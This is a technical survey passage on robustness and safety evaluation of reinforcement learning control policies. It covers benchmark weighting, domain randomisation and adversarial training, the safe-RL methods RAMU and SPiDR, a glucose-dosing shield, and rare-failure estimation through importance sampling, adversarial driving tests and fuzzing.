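Chen and colleagues average the conditions within each factor, then the factors within each task, then the tasks, so a condition counts for more if its task has few others. In the online grid, a robot arm with motors at 10% of normal strength has three times the weight of Hopper with gravity at 90% of normal. Weighting all 110 conditions equally would raise the share of the three running and hopping robots from 50% to 65%. Both schemes are reasonable, but neither weights conditions by how often they occur in practice.

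A grid of test values can leave out the normal case. In Zouitine and colleagues' hardest setting for Hopper, the listed torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, but the robot's normal value is 3.53. An average over this grid counts a nearly weightless torso as much as any other and doesn't include the normal one.

The average $G(\pi)$ equals the expected return in use only if each weight $w_\phi$ matches the real frequency of that condition. Suppose the two Hopper policies spend 80% of their time at normal gravity, 9% at each of the milder changes and 1% at each extreme. The fast policy then falls in about 2% of episodes and the slow one in 11%. The slow policy fell less often than the fast one on the equally weighted grid because the two extremes made up 40% of that test.

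Testers rarely know the real frequencies, but they can work out how common extreme conditions would have to be before the ranking changed. If the milder changes keep their combined 18% share, the slow policy falls less often only when the extremes take up more than about 21% of the robot's time. An engineer who does not know whether the true figure is 1% or 3% may still be sure it is below 21%.

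## Do robust training methods keep both performance and safety as conditions change?

Robust training methods usually raise a policy's return under changed conditions, but their advantage shrinks as the changes grow, and most of them do nothing to keep a policy within a safety limit. The broadest evidence on return comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones over 220 settings in their main grid. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest severity and by 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where a strong reference policy scores about 100. Scores declined in both groups as severity rose.

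The robust and standard groups also differ in how their methods learn. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and online and offline methods face partly different tasks. If every method counted equally and online methods scored 20 points higher than offline ones, this imbalance alone would give the robust group a lead of about two points. It is fairer to compare each robust method with the standard algorithm it builds on.

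### Random physics and learned attacks

Domain randomisation changes the simulator. At the start of each training episode, it draws physical settings $\xi$ from a distribution $\mu$, and the policy learns to maximise its average return over the draws:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,[\,J(\pi,\xi)\,].$$

DR-SAC adds domain randomisation to the standard algorithm SAC. It trains the running and hopping robots with gravity, body properties and motor strength drawn from between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. Because training optimises average performance, the policy can still perform badly in unlikely conditions within that range.

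ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) changes what the policy observes. It trains two networks in turn. One is the policy, and the other is an adversary that may shift each reading by up to $\epsilon$ and earns $-r_t$ whenever the policy earns $r_t$. ATLA-SA adds a penalty,

$$\kappa \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big),$$

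which is large when some permitted false observation $\hat s$ would greatly change the policy's action probabilities. The SA-DDQN policies in the Atari experiments had a similar penalty. ATLA-SA also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it recognise a lasting disturbance. In the benchmark's main grid, both online versions build on PPO.

This table shows the gains in points, with 95% intervals:

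| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Methods in that comparison | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning (ATLA, ATLA-SA and one other) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the environment (DR-SAC, RARL) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
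| Offline, alters the recorded data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generates futures with a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

Both online types clearly improve on their base algorithms. The offline evidence is weaker because two of the three intervals include zero and the third is based on a single method. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed recordings contain few of the conditions in the tests, and that offline methods often learn cautiously to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions.

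### Extra training and familiar tests

ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while plain PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets from the original ATLA paper, which made the same unequal comparison. Their learning curves show PPO making meaningful progress between 1 and 2 million steps, so it might have improved further with another 3 million. Training PPO for 5 million steps would show how much of the gain comes from the attacks rather than the longer training, and also giving it ATLA-SA's memory would separate out the advantage of memory.

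Domain randomisation has an advantage because some of the tests resemble its training conditions. The mildest test values lie at the edge of DR-SAC's training range, and some values outside that range are also close to conditions it has trained on. DR-SAC draws gravity and motor strength independently, so it sometimes trains with motors at 0.9 times normal strength and gravity at 1.1 times normal, which gives a strength-to-weight ratio of 0.82 times normal. A test with motors at 0.8 and normal gravity has a ratio of 0.8, so it is only slightly harder in that respect. But DR-SAC is one of 14 robust methods, so this overlap explains little of the group's overall lead.

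Attacks in the test grid are a smaller problem. Under the benchmark's weighting, the eight settings that oppose or rotate the policy's actions make up one-eighteenth of the total, so even a 20-point advantage on those settings would add about one point to a method's average.

### Which method copes with which change?

On the smaller grid of 44 Hopper settings, DR-SAC was the best online method under delays and changed physics, while ATLA-SA was the best under changed observations and actions. The best offline method depended on the source of change.

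Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths. This is only half true of the online leaders, DR-SAC and ATLA-SA, because they target physics and observations respectively and each led in its own area. Surprisingly, DR-SAC also did well with delays, though it never trained with them, and ATLA-SA did well when motor commands were disturbed, though its adversary never altered them. ATLA-SA may have coped with these disturbances because a false reading leads to a wrong action, so a policy that learns to recover from false readings also learns to recover from wrong actions. RARL also targets physics but did not lead in any of these four areas. A stated target is therefore a poor basis for choosing between methods.

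Some of DR-SAC's lead over ATLA-SA on Hopper may come from SAC, the algorithm it builds on, rather than from its robust training. ATLA-SA builds on PPO. In this benchmark, algorithms of SAC's type generally score higher on running and hopping robots, while those of PPO's type do better in a maze and in car racing.

ATLA-SA's lead also doesn't reflect robustness to natural change alone, because four of the ten online observation and action settings are attacks. The two observation attacks have limits of 0.02 and 0.05, below the 0.075 that ATLA-SA trained with on Hopper. They also require a network without memory, but ATLA-SA's network has memory, so they may have been weaker against it than against other policies. Separate averages for noise and attacks would make the result much easier to interpret.

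### When several things change at once

Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and the offline method RORL, which they chose as the strongest of their kind, under combined changes. The Hopper test used the mix of altered physics, pushes, motor noise and delay described earlier. The test on Pusher, a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal, combined altered physics, irregular timing, sensor noise and a goal moved by 0.25 metres. Both methods fell below half of their nominal score in both tasks.

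Physics changes lowered scores the most in each task, but the second most harmful change varied by task. Delay alone cut Hopper's score by about two-thirds, although the delay was only one or two decisions, or 8 to 16 milliseconds. A balancing robot falls if it corrects its movement too late, while a robot arm can usually correct late without failing. On Pusher, moving the goal cut the score by about a quarter.

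These results do not show that every robust method fails under combined changes. DR-SAC was a more natural candidate than ATLA-SA for the Hopper combination, which consists mostly of physics changes and delay, the two areas where DR-SAC had done better. Some of the arm's more extreme physics settings may also have made the task impossible.

### Does attack training harm natural robustness?

Korkmaz's claim that attack-trained policies cope worse with natural changes does not hold as a general rule. Three of the five online methods that have a base algorithm for comparison train against attacks: ATLA, ATLA-SA and the PPO version of RARL. If the two ATLA methods had brought no gain on average, the third method in their group would have had to gain at least 16.5 points to produce the group's average of 5.5. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that attack training, or the longer training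 it involved, helped.

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence about safety that does not depend on extra training steps. They trained policies for five simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 100 per episode, then changed the physics. The attack-trained policies had practised with an adversary that took over 5% of their actions and tried to raise the cost. No adversary was present in the tests. Return and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning:

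| Training method | Policies within budget | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, same property as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Attack training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU without extra weight on bad outcomes | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |

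Attack training kept the largest share of policies within budget under ordinary changes in physics. Domain randomisation helped a great deal when the designers had correctly guessed which property would change, but hardly at all otherwise.

These results don't contradict Korkmaz's brightness experiment, which used Atari policies that learn from pixels. The main grid of Chen and colleagues has only one task with camera images, car racing, and varies the car's physics there, not the track's appearance. It therefore doesn't test whether attack training on images weakens a policy under new lighting.

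### A drawer opened at the wrong price

Chen and colleagues tested safety separately, in two tasks with simulated robots. They compared PPO, domain randomisation (DR-PPO) and ATLA with RAMU and SPiDR, two methods designed for both robustness and safety. All five are based on PPO.

On one task, the drawer test mentioned earlier, SPiDR and DR-PPO both had a 99.6% success rate, but SPiDR stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO never did.

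PPO, DR-PPO and ATLA trained without the cost constraint, so DR-PPO was not trained to protect the joints even under nominal conditions. This result therefore does not prove that the changed conditions caused DR-PPO's violations. The comparison also lacks a policy trained with both domain randomisation and the constraint, which would show how much SPiDR's own mechanism adds.

In the other task, the G1 humanoid walks while its commands arrive 20 to 80 milliseconds late, and it counts as safe if it stays up for the full 20 seconds. The two policies with the highest returns under other unfamiliar conditions survived only about a quarter of these episodes. SPiDR had the best survival rate and the best return under delay.

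Differences in training may explain part of this result. PPO and RAMU trained without delays, while SPiDR trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, which covered most of the test conditions. It is unclear whether DR-PPO trained with delays, because the general training ranges for the humanoid include them, but the settings listed for DR-PPO on that robot mention only corrupted observations and pushes. If it did not, we can conclude little about domain randomisation from its survival rate.

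### How RAMU works

RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty) needs only one training environment. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the method invents several alternative outcomes by stretching or shrinking the movement:

$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)(1+x).$$

Queeney and Benosman draw a separate $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 for each reading. If a joint turned from 10 to 20 degrees, the alternatives lie between 18 and 22 degrees.

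RAMU then estimates the future cost from each of five alternatives, sorts the estimates from worst to best and takes a weighted average. With the setting used in the experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five estimates are 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, the plain average is 20, but RAMU trains the policy as if the cost were about 31. It treats future reward the same way, with the most weight on the lowest estimate.

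Most of the benefit came from generating alternative outcomes. Weighting them equally raised the share of policies within budget from 51% to 74%, and the unequal weights added another six points. RAMU's guarantee covers worst-case reweightings of these invented outcomes, so it does not extend to outcomes that the stretching never produces. The method also draws a new $x$ for every transition, so it poorly represents a heavy load that stays on the robot all day.

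A stricter method protects against the worst transition instead of a reweighted average. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports that this method stayed safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned a slightly lower return.

### How SPiDR works

SPiDR starts from domain randomisation with a cost constraint. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, point out that such a policy can meet its budget on average across the simulators and still exceed it on the real machine. They prove a bound on the difference:

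$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $C_\xi$ is the expected cost in a simulator with settings $\xi$, and $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the distance between the next states in this simulator and in reality. $L$ measures how sharply the expected future cost changes with the state. The bound suggests adding a penalty when the policy enters situations where the simulator may be wrong.

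Nobody can measure $D$ without the real machine, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators in its place. At every training step, it runs the same action from the same state in $n$ simulators with different settings, then adds the variance of the predicted next states to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Suppose three simulators predict that a car taking a bend fast will slide 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 metres, a variance of 0.087. If the car takes the bend slowly, they predict 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 metres, a variance of 0.00007. With $\lambda = 10$, the fast turn gets an added penalty of 0.87 and the slow one almost none, so the policy can learn to slow down without having a collision first.

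The formal guarantee assumes an ideal penalty at least as large as the effect of the gap between simulation and reality. Variance can replace that penalty only under further assumptions, chiefly that the real machine behaves much like the randomised simulators taken together. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, the variance can be low even though all of them are wrong.

### Constraints under changed physics

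As and colleagues compared SPiDR with constrained domain randomisation, a comparison missing from the drawer task. In five of their six simulated tasks, testing changed properties that had stayed fixed in training. For a running four-legged robot, for example, training varied the strength of some motors, and testing also varied floor friction, torso density and the strength of other motors. SPiDR met its average cost budget in all six tasks, whereas ordinary constrained training and constrained domain randomisation met it in none.

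In the remaining task, a race car, the test simulator included the forces between tyre and ground, but all the training simulators ignored them. Only SPiDR stayed within budget, which is encouraging given this shared omission. Perhaps the training simulators' predictions differed most at high speed, where tyre forces also matter most.

Two simpler remedies failed on the car. Domain randomisation still broke the limit after As and colleagues widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. They also trained with a cost budget of zero, to leave a margin for the real car. This reduced the cost, but not enough, because the training algorithm never reached zero cost even in simulation. A tighter budget also requires equal caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

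The researchers then ran the policies on a real remote-controlled car and a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Constrained domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce performance much. On the car, it earned more reward because constrained domain randomisation often overshot the target. On the Go1, RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, although it had trained without domain randomisation and might do better with it.

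The need to choose $\lambda$ weakens the claim that SPiDR is safe when first deployed in the real world. The SPiDR paper recommends starting with a large value and lowering it while monitoring the real-world cost, so the first run is safe only if the initial guess is large enough. The benchmark's favourable results for SPiDR are not fully independent, because Laixi Shi is an author of both papers.

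### Patients the policy has never met

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested constraints in simulated diabetes care, a very different setting. A policy recommends insulin doses and meals, and the main measure is *time in range*, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. They trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on a single patient for each combination of age group and diabetes type, then tested them on patients who differed in traits such as sensitivity to insulin.

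Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time on the training patients, but 74% to 78% of the time on new patients. The average drop was about ten percentage points, or two and a half hours a day. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements, and all seven algorithms missed both on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed on its training patients, keeping glucose in range 37% of the time.

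Results differed more between familiar and unfamiliar patients than among the seven algorithms, so a better constraint algorithm alone would probably not close the gap. However, training on one patient is an extreme choice, and training on many simulated patients might have helped. The tests also ran for seven days, while training episodes lasted one day, so errors had more time to build up.

Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a *shield*, a program that checks the policy's recommendations during use. For each of the policy's most likely actions, the shield predicts the patient's glucose over the coming hours, and it makes actions with dangerous forecasts less likely. The prediction model, unlike the policy, adapts to each patient from recent readings. If glucose drops below 60, the shield blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates.

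For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by 14 points for the best-placed algorithms, to as much as 95%. For type 1 patients, six algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points and two lost slightly. Among type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose with every algorithm, but three also produced wider glucose swings, which carry their own risks. The shield can only choose among the policy's candidate actions, so it did little for PCPO.

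The shield also guarantees that a permitted action leads to dangerously low glucose with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that the forecast is too high by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$ and the shield adds a margin of $\varepsilon$ to the danger threshold. But the forecast has to be that accurate for the new patient, so the guarantee depends on how well the forecast, rather than the policy, handles distribution shift. An unannounced meal could break the guarantee. Kwon and colleagues also switch off the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 because it overreacts to noise there, even though low blood sugar begins at 70.

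Two papers from October 2026 test safety checks for robots. *SAFTER* (2026) tests filters for a navigating robot on obstacle layouts at three levels of difference from the training layouts. Its filter raised the success rate, but successful trips generally took longer than with filters that check only the robot's current state. *SEVI* (2026) tests a learned estimate of danger separately from the policy that uses it. The tests move the camera and the objects and, on a real robot plugging in a USB cable, add unfamiliar clutter. The task and the definition of danger stay the same, so an error in the estimate is a failure of the safety check even if the robot does no damage.

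## How are rare failures in realistic conditions found and counted?

A policy that stays safe in most conditions may fail so rarely that a benchmark with 20 episodes per condition never records a failure. A tester needs to find out how the policy fails and how often. Directed search can find a failure hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing, but estimating the failure probability is much harder to speed up.

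### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, with conditions drawn from a distribution $D$. The chance that $N$ independent episodes all go well is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$ after a clean record:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean episodes. If one episode fails, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the tester needs about 47,000. In the earlier Hopper example, the fast policy never fell in 20 episodes at normal gravity, but its true fall rate there could still be as high as 14%.

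Estimating a failure rate takes more episodes than bounding it, because the estimate's precision depends on the number of failures observed. Getting within 30% of the true rate, at 90% confidence, takes about 30 failures, which means about 300,000 episodes if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that considers one at-fault accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker can tolerate at most one such accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, it would need 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show that its car meets this standard.

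The rule also assumes that the episodes are independent draws from $D$. Thirty thousand runs in one dry warehouse do not measure the failure rate on wet floors. If the developer retrains the policy, the failure-free record applies only to the old version.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of episodes by running dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correcting for this. Let $D(\phi)$ be the probability of conditions $\phi$ in use, $Q(\phi)$ their probability in the test, and $f(\phi)$ the chance that the policy fails in them. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ changes nothing:

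$$p = \sum_\phi D(\phi)\,f(\phi) = \sum_\phi Q(\phi)\,\frac{D(\phi)}{Q(\phi)}\,f(\phi).$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from $Q$, in which each failure counts as $D/Q$ of a failure. The tester therefore runs $n$ episodes under $Q$ and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D(\phi_i)}{Q(\phi_i)}\,I_i,$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ failed and 0 otherwise.

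Take the earlier robot that meets dry, wet and icy floors. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them on ice:

| Floor | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Falls | Weighted falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Wet | 9% | 40% | 0.225 | 4 of 400 | 0.9 |
| Ice | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 of 500 | 2.0 |

The robot fell in 10.4% of the test episodes, but after weighting, the estimated failure probability is 0.29%, or 2.9 falls per 1,000 episodes. Ordinary sampling would have produced about three falls in the same number of episodes, too few for a useful estimate.

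The method underestimates the failure probability when the tester never samples some of the conditions in which the policy fails. Suppose the robot also falls in one dry-floor episode in 200, when sunlight glares off the floor, and the tester runs no dry-floor episodes because they seem safe. The true failure probability is then 0.74%, but the estimate stays near 0.29% however many episodes the tester runs. For the estimate to be right on average, $Q(\phi)$ must be above zero wherever $D(\phi)f(\phi)$ is.

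Adding a few dry-floor episodes meets that condition but barely helps. With 10 of them in 1,000, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing no dry-floor fall and getting an estimate of about 0.29%. If one fall does occur, its weight of 90 pushes the estimate above 9%. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every test puts it far too low. The tester can't detect this from the error bar, because it is calculated from the same sample.

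One safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes from $D$, so that no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random result if it contains at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can't reveal a missed region that is too rare for the random tests to reach.

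### Searching natural starting conditions

Uesato and colleagues applied these ideas to two simulated tasks. In one, a policy drives a car around a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. Their search, unlike the pixel attacks described earlier, uses only starting conditions that the task could produce.

A search for rare failures needs some failures to learn from, but one typical humanoid policy, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell only about once in 110,000. The researchers therefore used records from training, when earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. To find a fall, they drew 10,000 natural starting poses,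 ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

They estimated the failure probability by sampling starting conditions in proportion to $D(\phi)\sqrt{f(\phi)}$, where $D(\phi)$ is the probability that condition $\phi$ occurs naturally and $f(\phi)$ is the network's prediction of how likely it is to lead to failure. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the same starting condition sometimes leads to failure and sometimes does not. With it, a pose that always causes a fall is oversampled ten times as heavily as one that causes a fall 1% of the time, whereas sampling in proportion to $D(\phi)f(\phi)$ would make the ratio a hundred.

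| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| *Speed-up* | *198 times* | *3,100 times* |
| To estimate the failure probability, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure probability, weighted sampling | 750 | 15,000 |
| *Speed-up* | *14 times* | *34 times* |

The search figures are medians over five policies. The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

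Search speeds up far more than estimation because it can return to the same weak spot repeatedly, while an estimate has to cover every weak spot that matters. The search speed-ups exclude the time needed to train the prediction network. With training time included, search was 27 times faster than random testing in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random episodes of the driving task and 20 million of the humanoid task. This is good evidence that the method works on these two tasks. Nobody could run the same check on a policy that fails once in a billion episodes.

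The method also assumes that the finished policy fails in ways related to its earlier versions. If late training introduces a new weakness, the network may rate those conditions as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. The same problem affected a simpler search that reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This search typically found a humanoid fall after about 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one of the five policies, which had learned to handle all the old conditions while remaining vulnerable to others.

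A good estimate of the failure rate also helps a developer choose which version of a policy to release. Among 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training, 36 never failed in the random tests, so those tests couldn't rank them. The version chosen by weighted sampling failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Failure rates rose and fell during training, and the last version was not the most reliable.

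### Disturbances in the middle of an episode

Many accidents depend on what happens after the start, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another driver braking. *Adaptive stress testing*, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches over such events. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in 2018. At each step $t$, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a pedestrian's next movement, and looks for the sequence that maximises

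$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among those that end in a failure. Here $P(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the natural probability of the disturbance in state $s_t$.

The sum of logarithms favours plausible accidents. If one collision requires a single movement with a probability of one in a million, and another requires ten movements that each have a probability of one half, the search ranks the second higher, because its probability is about one in a thousand. An engineer therefore sees the most likely crash the search found, which is more useful than a bizarre one. But the probability of that crash is not the total failure probability, because thousands of other sequences may also end in a crash.

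Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) combined this kind of mid-episode search with importance sampling in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They first modelled ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. Each second, every simulated driver chooses among 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations) with the frequencies found in the recordings.

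The test then makes a few of these drivers more dangerous. For each driver, it multiplies the natural frequency of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash, then adds up the results. The driver with the highest total becomes the main threat. Its next manoeuvre is drawn from the natural frequencies with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise from a distribution that favours dangerous moves. The other drivers behave normally. The test altered only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the tested car, or roughly six per mile.

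Each crash is weighted by the probability of its manoeuvres in natural traffic divided by their probability in the test. For example, if a driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times in natural traffic, but does so half the time in the test, a crash that follows counts as 0.0002 of a crash. If the crash required two such manoeuvres, their weights are multiplied.

This method needed about 500 times fewer tests than natural traffic to reach the same precision for one driving policy, and about 6,000 times fewer for another. Testers do not need to know how the car makes decisions, because they predict its behaviour with a standard driving model. A poor prediction makes the test less efficient but does not bias the result, provided that dangerous manoeuvres still have some chance of being sampled.

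The estimate depends on the traffic model. The recordings cover only daytime highway driving on dry roads, at 20 to 40 metres per second, so the resulting accident rate applies only to those conditions.

### Training the traffic to test the car

In a follow-up, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when the surrounding drivers should behave dangerously. Standard reinforcement learning failed at this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. After the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data (99.3% of all time steps in one experiment), the network learned to cause crashes.

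On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of these adversarial tests and 0.000016% of tests in natural traffic, about 20,000 times less often. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate in natural traffic agreed to within the experiment's precision. The natural-traffic estimate took 190 million tests of 400 metres each, while the adversarial one took about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

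A high crash count can be misleading. In another version of the training, the network learned from traffic it controlled, and it caused more and more crashes as training went on. But the weighted estimate from the resulting test was too low, because the network had become better at producing crashes without covering all the ways the car could crash.

Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with a calculated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. Nobody can drive 20 million track tests to check these estimates, so the main reason to trust them is the agreement found in simulation.

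The same group has since added a test of basic skills. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a "driver licensing test" of 14 set scenarios with a statistical test in simulated traffic. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed six of the 14 scenarios according to the abstract, but eight according to the main text. In the statistical test, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

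At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, so Autoware did not really need an accelerated test. The method matters more for systems close to human performance. The statistical test also revealed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the set scenarios had not targeted. The developers then fixed it.

The licensing test can miss infrequent crashes because it runs each case only three times. A car fails if it crashes in any run, but a car that crashes 10% of the time in some case would still pass that case 73% of the time.

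SafeBench (2022), a benchmark for self-driving policies, also generates dangerous scenarios. It combines several types of traffic situation with several algorithms for making them harder, and it reported a trade-off between driving well in ordinary traffic and driving well in the generated scenarios. Developers can use such a benchmark to compare policies in difficult situations, but its collision rates don't estimate crash rates on the road, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur.

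### Fuzzing: many crashes, or many kinds of crash?

Software testers have long used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program many altered inputs until it fails. For a control policy, the input is usually a starting configuration, such as the shape of the terrain or the position of other cars. A fuzzer alters configurations, runs the policy and uses the results to choose what to alter next.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per run and five runs in each of three simulated environments: MountainCar, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill; BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground; and CARLA, a detailed city-driving simulator. A "crash" includes any failure to finish the task in time. These are average results for two of the environments:

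| Method | BipedalWalker: tests run | BipedalWalker: crashes | BipedalWalker: crashes per 100 tests | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: groups of similar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 140 | 7.4 |
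| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, though in MountainCar it barely beat random testing, by 5,861 to 5,731. Random testing came second in both MountainCar and BipedalWalker, because no time goes into choosing what to test next. Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies often left out random testing, which made some fuzzers look more useful than they are.

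MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA is less certain. Its crash count varied by 55% between runs, so its gap of 134 crashes over random testing is less than two standard errors. When Kang and colleagues grouped crashes by how the car moved, MDPFuzz's fell into only two groups, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model, which creates unusual configurations using a model similar to an image generator. Two crashes are counted as different if either the original starting configuration or the car's path differs, so hundreds of "unique" crashes may come from one flaw.

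The best method also depends on whether simulation time or the number of tests is the tighter limit. MDPFuzz found the most crashes per hour of simulation in BipedalWalker, but QDFuzz found more per test, at 5.6 crashes per 100 tests. The number of crashes found per test matters more on a physical robot, where every test takes an engineer's time and may break something.

The tested policies had failure rates of 1.1% to 7.2% under random testing, so the results may not carry over to a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that many fuzzers look for low rewards, but a well-trained policy gets high rewards almost everywhere. In a pole-balancing task, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show how close the policy came to failing.

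Lin and colleagues instead begin with conditions that are inherently hard, such as a high initial speed, and space the remaining tests evenly. This more than halved the effort needed to find a first failure compared with random testing. The gain is much smaller than that of Uesato and colleagues, but the method needs no records from the policy's training, which an outside tester may not have. Spacing tests evenly works well when failures fill a continuous block of conditions, but Lin and colleagues also found policies whose failures were isolated points, which are much easier to miss.

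### Was the task possible?

A fuzzer may generate conditions that no policy could handle, as may the extreme physics settings in some benchmarks. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if a second, more reliable policy succeeds in the same conditions. They use one such policy per environment instead of training a specialist for each condition.

The check may discard solvable cases that both policies fail. These may be the most important cases, because policies trained in the same simulator can share a weakness, as the self-taught Go programs did.

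In MountainCar and BipedalWalker, the second policy never failed in random tests, so the check should discard few ordinary cases. In CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5% of random tests and the tested policy in 7.2%. If the tested policy failed in every case where the second policy did, the check would discard about a third of the tested policy's failures. The share could be larger for fuzzers, which seek out difficult conditions. Kang and colleagues do not report how many cases the check removed. Publishing that number would make the counts easier to interpret, and a sample of the discarded cases could also be reviewed.

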